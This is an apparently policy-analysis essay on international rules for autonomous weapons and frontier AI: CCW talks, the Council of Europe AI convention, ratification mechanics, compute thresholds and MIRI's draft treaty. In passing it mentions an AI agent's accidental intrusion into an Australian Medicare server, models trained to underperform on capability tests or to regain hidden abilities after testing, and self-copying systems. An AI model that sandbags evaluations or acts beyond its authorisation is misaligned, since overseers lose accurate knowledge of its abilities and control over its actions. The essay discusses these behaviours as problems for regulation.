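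On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Delegates discussed it the following week at a preparatory meeting, for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is, which the US delegate said the group had long been unable to do, and recognises that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. Brazil complained that earlier references to reliability, predictability and traceability had disappeared and that the wording on prohibitions was weaker. Austria blamed a few delegations for fundamental changes at the last minute. By working through consensus, the group got the countries that build these weapons to accept a common description of them, but it gave up safeguards that many other states wanted.

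Opponents of a treaty gave several reasons at the same meeting. Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India wanted to protect legitimate research, avoid stigmatising a technology that is still changing, and allow more time for discussion. The United States also asked for more time, with specialist subgroups to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The American point has some merit, since a rule is of little use if nobody can apply it to a real weapon. Russia's argument is weaker because humanitarian law consists largely of broad standards, such as the ban on attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and if each state also decides what counts as control, it can decide for itself whether its weapons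 comply.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for another General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Before the CCW's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

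The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same morning. According to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU para regular el uso* (2026), Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, and accused the EU of irresponsible behaviour. Campaigners suspected another motive, that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. For much of the week, delegates could only talk informally behind closed doors. On the last scheduled day, Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and minor amendments, The Straits Times reports in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*.

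One late draft would have opened negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mostly restated existing law, with further rules to be added where appropriate. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, citing AFP, quotes an unnamed diplomat who said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. The October vote supports him, because the United States and Israel also opposed negotiations then, and they had less need to object in Geneva while Russia was doing so.

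The parties reached a compromise on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The parties have moved from elaborating possible measures in 2021 to elaborating an instrument. They have not settled whether it will be legally binding, and in 2028 any single government will again be able to block agreement.

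In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, one more than the 65 needed for a majority. If all 66 had voted for the seven-state proposal, it could have passed under a simple-majority rule. The campaign also pointed to Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a negotiating conference open to all states. That would start talks, but they might not lead to a protocol. Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the Convention itself, which states adopted without a vote, so an opponent could argue that it still had a veto.

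### Negotiating without the major powers

Governments that cannot get past a veto can take the subject to another forum. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban outside the CCW, at a conference that could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, partly for its mines in Korea, and left when the others refused. The ban opened for signature in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2017 a conference convened by the UN General Assembly adopted a ban on nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of these three treaties.

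Russia, which joined neither treaty, has used both landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States, which also joined neither, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. The treaties have still had some effect on states outside them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, when it was struggling to get government approval for foreign sales.

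States have already had to choose between a strong text without the major powers and a weak one with them. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions, and Russia and China were expected to take part. About 50 states, many of them parties to the 2008 treaty, rejected it because it would have given legal cover to newer models. Their decision was defensible for cluster munitions because a country that destroys its stock makes its own territory and its future battlefields safer whatever Russia does, and because a weaker rule might have undone some of the stigma attached to the weapons.

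The same reasoning works less well for frontier AI. If the danger is a race, or a model that escapes its developer's control, restraint by 100 countries without advanced models would hardly reduce it. Singapore made a similar point about autonomous weapons at the September meeting, saying that a binding treaty could hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Korea and South Africa both warned against splitting the work between forums, although South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. For frontier AI, a modest first text that includes the United States and China is better than a strict one without them, as long as it creates real duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and doesn't let one state block every later addition.

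That condition is hard to meet, so a coalition without the major powers may be worth having as a fallback. AI developers depend on foreign customers and on foreign suppliers such as ASML far more than mine-makers did. States with large markets or essential suppliers could require safety tests before granting access, which would give companies outside the treaty a commercial reason to comply. The coalition should keep its rules compatible with a later agreement that includes the major powers, and it should not claim to have stopped the race.

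### Binding every state through the Security Council

The Security Council can bind states that would never sign a treaty. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's network for smuggling and selling nuclear technology, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540. Using its power to respond to threats to peace, it ordered every state not to support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw such activities and keep effective controls over related materials, borders and exports. No parliament had to ratify the resolution before it took effect. A comparable treaty would have taken years, and the states with the weakest controls might have stayed out.

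Some governments objected that 15 Council members were legislating for the whole world. Another weakness is practical, as resolution 1540 lets each state decide which controls are "effective". A committee collects national reports and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot inspect a laboratory without permission or punish a state that does nothing. On the three scales, the resolution scores high on obligation, fairly low on precision and low on delegation.

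The veto limits what the Security Council can order states to do. Resolution 1540 passed because all five permanent members feared nuclear terrorism and none had to give up a weapon of its own. The Council could similarly order every state to protect the most dangerous AI models from theft, or to make it a crime to use a model to build a biological weapon. But the United States and China could each veto a limit on how powerful a model anyone may train, so a resolution imposing one would need their agreement, just as a treaty would.

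## Turning an agreed text into a binding obligation

Resolution 1540 bound every state as soon as the Security Council adopted it, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. States usually consent after their ministries and parliaments have examined the text, and the treaty takes effect only once enough states have consented. A government can therefore take credit for signing a treaty and then leave it unratified for years. The first treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU). It opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force at the end of November 2026.

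### Adoption and signature

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. A committee of Council of Europe governments finished the AI convention in March 2024, after talks that the United States, Canada and Japan joined as observers. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. After that, a government that disliked a provision could stay out of the treaty or use any exceptions the text allowed, but it couldn't change the wording on its own.

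On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatures to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, none of them from China. Fifteen came from Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six came from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 members.

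Signature already has a legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes signature as less than full legal commitment but more than a political gesture. The duty is narrow because a signatory doesn't have to follow the treaty's rules before the treaty binds it. Suppose a treaty required states to scrap AI chips above a certain number. A signatory that shipped its surplus to a country outside the treaty would probably violate Article 18, since nobody could then scrap those chips under the treaty, but one that kept using its surplus probably would not. The Council of Europe convention is so general that it is hard to think of an act that would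 defeat its purpose.

A government can also end the interim duty by letter. In May 2002 the United States told the UN that it did not intend to join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, and so had no obligations arising from President Clinton's signature. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention either, although it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

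### Ratification and the American routes

Ratification combines a domestic decision with an international act. In Britain, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can block it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. The state then deposits a document of ratification with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original text and records who has joined. Other states recognise only the deposit, so a parliamentary vote alone does not make a state a party.

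The United States can enter into an international agreement in several ways. The Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can stop a treaty if all 100 vote. Presidents therefore conclude most international agreements as executive agreements, either with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress or on their own authority.

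| Route | Who approves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved 74–26 in 1997 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house | North American Free Trade Agreement, approved 61–38 in the Senate in 1993 |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | The 1981 accords with Iran that freed the American embassy hostages |

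The trade agreement would have failed as a Senate treaty, because 61 votes out of 99 is less than two-thirds. The route hardly matters to other countries. All three kinds of agreement can be treaties under the Vienna Convention, and Article 46 prevents a state from escaping a treaty by arguing that its president exceeded his powers, unless the violation was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

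The Senate's consent also does not guarantee that an agreement will last. In 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 missile-defence treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. A two-thirds vote shows that both parties supported the agreement at the time, which may make a later president hesitate to withdraw. A statute gives firmer protection because a president cannot repeal it. If Congress approves an AI agreement by passing a law that also requires companies to test their models, those duties survive even if the president leaves the agreement.

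A sole executive agreement gives the least protection, since the president can direct companies only under powers that Congress has already granted. In 2023 President Biden used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Another US statute bars the executive from agreeing to militarily significant limits on the country's armaments, except through a Senate treaty or with authority from Congress. It is unsettled whether an AI model can count as an armament, but a president who signed a training limit without Congress would invite the objection that this statute forbids it. A congressional-executive agreement seems the best choice for such a limit, because it needs fewer senators than a treaty does and can put the domestic rules in place at the same time. Congress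 used this route to approve the 1972 interim arms control agreement on Soviet and American missiles.

### What the AI convention would require

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. Parties must take measures to protect human dignity and autonomy, equality and privacy, and to ensure transparency, oversight and accountability. They must also promote reliability, and the convention calls on them to allow supervised testing of new systems. Most of these provisions require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet the requirement need not pass new ones.

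The duties on risk assessment and remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to help decide who receives a disability benefit. Under Article 16, its government must have measures in place to identify and reduce risks to people's rights, monitor the system, document the results and, where appropriate, test the system before first use. If the system can significantly affect human rights, Article 14 calls for giving a rejected claimant enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, a party must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The convention itself bans no uses of AI, but parties must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

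Many treaties let a state make reservations when it joins, which are statements that exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for that state. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would be incompatible with its object and purpose. Other parties may object, and a reservation generally works both ways, so they need not apply the affected provision towards the reserving state either. The AI convention permits only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks power over some of the subjects covered. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the drafters had already written the most important exceptions into the text.

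One of these concerns private companies. Article 3(1)(a) applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but can change it at any time. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations. The EU declared that it would apply them through its AI Act of 2024 to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The Dutch Treaty Database listed no other declarations in October 2026.

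*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, describes this arrangement as a compromise. The European Commission wanted the rules to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted them to cover companies only if a state opted in. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the Biden administration's negotiators accepted binding duties only for public uses of AI, including work that companies do for the government, because existing US law already gave the administration authority there. The difficulty of getting new duties through Congress therefore shaped the text before anyone signed it. The Commission did secure a rule that each party must state its choice openly.

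The positions were reversed on national security. US officials wanted to include it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The final text does not require a party to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence.

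Another exemption matters more for accidents like the Medicare breach. The convention does not generally apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agent was an internal model, so a government could argue that the exemption covered it. Australia could answer that a model able to break into a health agency's server threatens people's privacy, so the convention applies to the test. The convention currently binds neither country, because the United States has not ratified it and Australia, which took part in the negotiations, has not signed it.

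Each party would have to appoint one or more independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance. It would also have to report within two years of joining and periodically after that. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would discuss how parties apply the convention and could recommend how to interpret it. Non-European parties would help pay for its work. The Conference could not inspect companies or punish governments. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention would therefore be high on obligation but low on precision and delegation on the scales of Abbott and colleagues.

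### The case for and against it

The convention's defenders value its breadth. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, welcomed it at the signing as a common approach to AI that fits democratic values (Eunews). Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that a binding treaty had to leave governments room to fit its duties into different legal systems. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, writes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the drafters lowered the level of protection as the talks went on, but that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker and the principles can guide the interpretation of human rights law. This matters because the European Court of Human Rights can already rule against all 46 Council of Europe members, and it regularly uses the Council's other treaties to interpret the European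 Convention on Human Rights.

Critics object mainly to how the treaty treats companies and security services. Civil society groups argued during the talks that most of the risks come from AI that private firms design and use, and that leaving firms out would make the treaty symbolic. The companies' behaviour supports this argument. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and other firms and business groups sent representatives, but Hoxtell found that private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time it was clear that the treaty would create no new direct duties for companies. He expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effectiveness, although they also made it acceptable to more states.

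Each side has a point about a different kind of AI. The convention could give someone in a country without an AI law a way to challenge a benefit decision, and the Strasbourg court could build on the convention's principles. But the convention would do little about the most capable models, because it sets no limit on them, exempts most research and all military use, and lets each government decide how to deal with its own AI developers.

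### Counting the ratifications

The EU became the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, five days after the date of the Dutch list, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's log for November listed no further ratifications as of the 26th.

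Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them by member states. If the United States, Canada and Japan ratified next, there would be five ratifications but the convention would still not enter into force. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name, so unless more states sign, the two member-state ratifications must come from the other 14 member states that have signed.

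The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following the end of a three-month waiting period, which begins with the last necessary ratification. If that ratification came on 15 January 2027, the three months would end on 15 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. A ratification on 31 January would lead to the same date, but one on 1 February would delay entry into force until 1 June. A state that ratifies later has the same waiting period before the convention binds it.

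Some websites have misreported the convention's status. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) claimed that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed in its own name. The authoritative records are those of the treaty's depositary, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's own overview can also mislead, because it lists the EU under "Parties", although strictly there are no parties until the convention is in force.

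Portfolio gives two explanations for the slow progress, drawing on an essay by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Domestic approval takes time, and some governments may not want the Conference of the Parties to start work because it could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but so far serves mainly to announce what its signatories support. The second explanation is plausible, but the delay alone does not prove it. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications, including three by member states, and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. More than 70 states have since joined it, including the United States. The AI convention will have taken longer only if it is still not in force in the spring of 2027.

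### The 44 states of the test-ban treaty

A more demanding condition can keep a treaty out of force indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. India blocked the text in August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia therefore took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. The adopted text still contained Article XIV, under which the treaty will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors.

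The list was reasonable, because Britain, Russia and China did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, and a reactor is a rough sign that a country could build a bomb. India objected that the clause pressured it to join a treaty it had rejected. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. At the end of 2025 about 178 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 on the list were missing, and the treaty cannot enter into force without all 44.

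The treaty has had some influence anyway. Its monitoring network already operates, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea carried out declared nuclear tests. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, which makes suspicious events harder to investigate. The interim duty is also uncertain, because the Vienna Convention applies it to states that have ratified a treaty only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and thirty years looks like undue delay. Article XIV only lets the states that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up entry into force, and they cannot waive the list of required ratifications.

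An AI treaty would raise the same problem, because neither the United States nor China will want to be bound while the other is free. Instead of listing many states that must ratify, its drafters could have the treaty enter into force once ratified by states that account for a set share of the regulated activity. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances required 11 ratifications by states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it entered into force in under sixteen months. But on the UN scientific panel's estimates of computing power, states could meet a two-thirds threshold without China, though not without the United States. To require both, the threshold would have to exceed 85%, the combined share of all countries except China, and governments would first have to agree on how to count the chips.

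Naming the United States and China as states that must ratify would be simpler. Each could block the treaty from entering into force, but no third state could. The drafters could also let states that have ratified waive the condition among themselves. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America did this, and most countries in the region used the waiver, so the ban applied to them for decades before it applied to Argentina, Brazil and Chile in 1994. A waiver would let smaller states begin exchanging incident reports, for example, while they waited for the two countries to ratify.

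### From the treaty to the company

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires each party to perform it in good faith. The treaty does not normally apply to earlier events, so even a strict AI treaty that took effect in 2028 would give Australia no claim over the 2026 breach. Its duties bind only states until national law extends them to companies. American courts may also need legislation to enforce an international ruling. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that an International Court of Justice judgment on Mexican prisoners bound the country, but held that American courts could not enforce it without legislation from Congress, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, later that year.

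The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the domestic step can take. The United States ratified it in April 1997, four days before it entered into force, but Congress did not pass the law that applied it to industry until October 1998. The government then needed detailed regulations, and chemical companies' declarations did not reach the international inspectors until 2000. For about three years, the United States did not fully comply with the treaty, though it had done more than any other country to promote it. The law also allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain.

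The EU adopted the AI Act before it ratified the AI convention. Under the Commission's draft decision, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through that Act and other EU law. The Act applies directly to companies and lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Having this law in place made it easy for the EU to be the first to ratify, but it also meant that ratification required almost nothing new of companies in the EU.

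The convention will make more difference in states that have no such law, and the wording of the declaration matters there. Ukraine's promise of "other appropriate measures" names neither a statute nor a regulator, so other governments cannot tell what a Ukrainian AI company will have to do. A treaty on frontier AI could require each state, when it ratifies, to make a more specific declaration that names the law binding its developers and the agency that can fine them.

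## Defining what an AI agreement would forbid or require

A state's declaration about its own AI law is worth little unless the treaty specifies what that law must contain. A workable duty is clear enough for other governments to judge whether a state has broken it, and it depends on facts they can observe from outside. It also leaves no way for a state to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose.

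A clear rule can still be hard to verify. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic readings, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on measurements at the test sites. Other rules are easy to verify but fail to achieve their purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, but not of its cruisers, which could each be up to 10,000 tons. The navies then competed in building 10,000-ton cruisers.

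A rule on frontier AI could cover training compute, model capabilities, particular uses or behaviours, or what developers must test and report.

| Object of the rule | Clear enough to judge? | Observable from outside? | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, once the text says what to count | Partly, through chips and data centres | Better algorithms |
| Measured capabilities | Only for a specified test | Only with access to the model | Training a model to do badly on the test |
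| Forbidden uses or behaviours | Depends on the wording | Often only after the harm | Disputing the purpose of a system |
| Testing and reporting | Yes, with set triggers and deadlines | Partly, through records and whistleblowers | Not looking for incidents |

### Training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above a threshold of training compute. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so the threshold is a first filter for models that may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in this way.

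The treaty must still define what counts toward the limit. Chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so drafters need a rule for converting between number formats. They must also decide whether to count later fine-tuning. A developer could train a large model outside the treaty and then train a small one on its answers, a technique called distillation. The small model might have much of the large one's ability even if its own training stayed far below the limit.

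Nobody knows how much computation makes an AI system dangerous. The lowest threshold in Scholefield and colleagues' review is 10²¹ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four drafts in which outright bans begin at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷. The campaigner Andrea Miotti co-wrote both the 2023 proposal with a threshold of 10²¹ and a 2025 draft with a ban above 10²⁷. Some of this millionfold range reflects different aims, since a threshold for oversight can sensibly be lower than one for a ban, but much of it reflects guesswork.

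### Measured capabilities

A treaty could instead forbid models that can do specified things, such as copy themselves to other computers without help. This comes closer to the treaty's purpose. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a rule might never need relaxing, because it would restrict only what is dangerous. But he also notes that nobody has defined capability levels that developers could not get around.

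The tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's prompts can significantly change a model's results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not treat its own evaluations as proof that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that results are also more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that fails a biology exam probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one that passes may not be able to help, because answering questions is different from laboratory work. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

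The treaty therefore has to specify who must prove what. If a government must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, the model will be allowed when the results are ambiguous. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want the developer to show that it is safe. Regulators treat new medicines this way, but a strict version of the rule would stop almost any powerful model, since no one can yet prove that one is safe. Either way, testing a finished model comes late, because someone can steal the model once it exists, or its developer can retrain it after the test to restore a hidden ability.

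### Red lines

The third approach prohibits particular uses or behaviours whatever the size of the model. In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments look almost certain to miss. The organisers gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the final list to governments. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the call, argued that countries can at least agree on what AI must never do, even if they cannot agree on how to use it.

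There is a good argument for starting with human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in November 2024, when they agreed on little else about AI. But their statement was a political commitment, and neither government can inspect the other's command system to check whether it is being kept.

The scope of a red line also depends on how it describes intent. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it does not prohibit a laser that blinds people as a side effect. A red line against AI systems that break into computers would raise the same difficulty. If it covered only deliberate attacks, it would miss the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI called accidental, but if it covered every intrusion, even a careful state would be in breach after each accident. A better text would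 oblige states to make developers take specified precautions against intrusions, which would turn the red line into a duty to test and report.

### Duties to test and report

Reporting duties demand the least of governments and can be very precise. A 1986 convention, one of the two that followed Chernobyl, requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An AI treaty could set a deadline in hours. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have been almost four weeks late under a 72-hour rule counted from the company's own internal record of the Medicare incident. The company met a 48-hour standard when it reported another hack to New South Wales, so a short deadline is realistic.

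The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not count. A treaty could set a lower threshold, for example by requiring a report whenever an AI agent accesses a computer in another country without authorisation.

A company that never searches its records will have nothing to report. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to include keeping logs of what AI agents do and reviewing them regularly. The reporting deadline should run from when a competent review would have found the incident. Even then, reporting only tells other states about a danger, and it would do little against a government that is racing for a military advantage and does not want to stop.

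### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published draft of a treaty to stop such a race. It has 15 articles, each with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

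Article II defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test whether a system meets that definition. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the offence is exceeding those limits without permission.

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP, mainly because people will still have powerful models from before the agreement. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the code, the data and the expected compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. The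 agreement's technical body could make exceptions, even for banned runs, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The training ban starts below the recent state of the art. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

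Article V also limits where chips may be located. It measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if they are networked to work together. Owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models.

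The most contentious part is Article VIII, which restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and Article IX requires penalties strong enough to deter them. Research on specific applications would stay legal, but that boundary would be hard to draw. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate text, and an official applying Article VIII might well have approved the project as an application.

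The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft would also let the Council amend the treaty for all parties without their separate consent. This would make changes quick, but some 190 other states would be asked to accept in advance whatever the two governments agree.

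A state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a condition taken from older arms treaties, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after it left, the other parties could take what the draft calls protective actions against dangerous AI work in that state, including sabotage and military strikes.

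Finke recommends four months' notice instead, on the ground that developers have built a frontier data centre that fast. He reasons that if a country outside the agreement began catching up, the parties would need to be free to respond before it finished building. The shorter period makes sense if outsiders can obtain chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties can prevent this, in which case a quick exit mainly helps a party that wants to race.

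The draft is much vaguer about how the halt would end. Suggested conditions include a years-long record of success in making AI safe and an established consensus that the methods work, but the details are left open. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. He proposes a five-year term during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. A fixed term is easy to verify, but developers who expected it to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race.

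Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say it would give governments powers over chips and researchers that could serve authoritarian ends, though they think superintelligence poses a greater authoritarian threat. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

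They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. A government that thinks the risk is closer to one in a thousand might still want a treaty, but probably not this one.

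The paper also acknowledges that the political will does not exist, and it sketches a gradual start. First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would bring the full limits into force only after testing ways to check compliance.

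### How much sixteen chips can train

The chip limit supports the training limits, because a small group of chips would take years to break the ban. If 16 chips each have a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieve 40% of it, together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years.

| Set-up | FLOP per day | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ |
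|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips at 40% | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 18 days | 5 years |
| 8 chips at 40% | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 36 days | 10 years |
| 16 chips at 50%, with less precise numbers | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7 days | 2 years |
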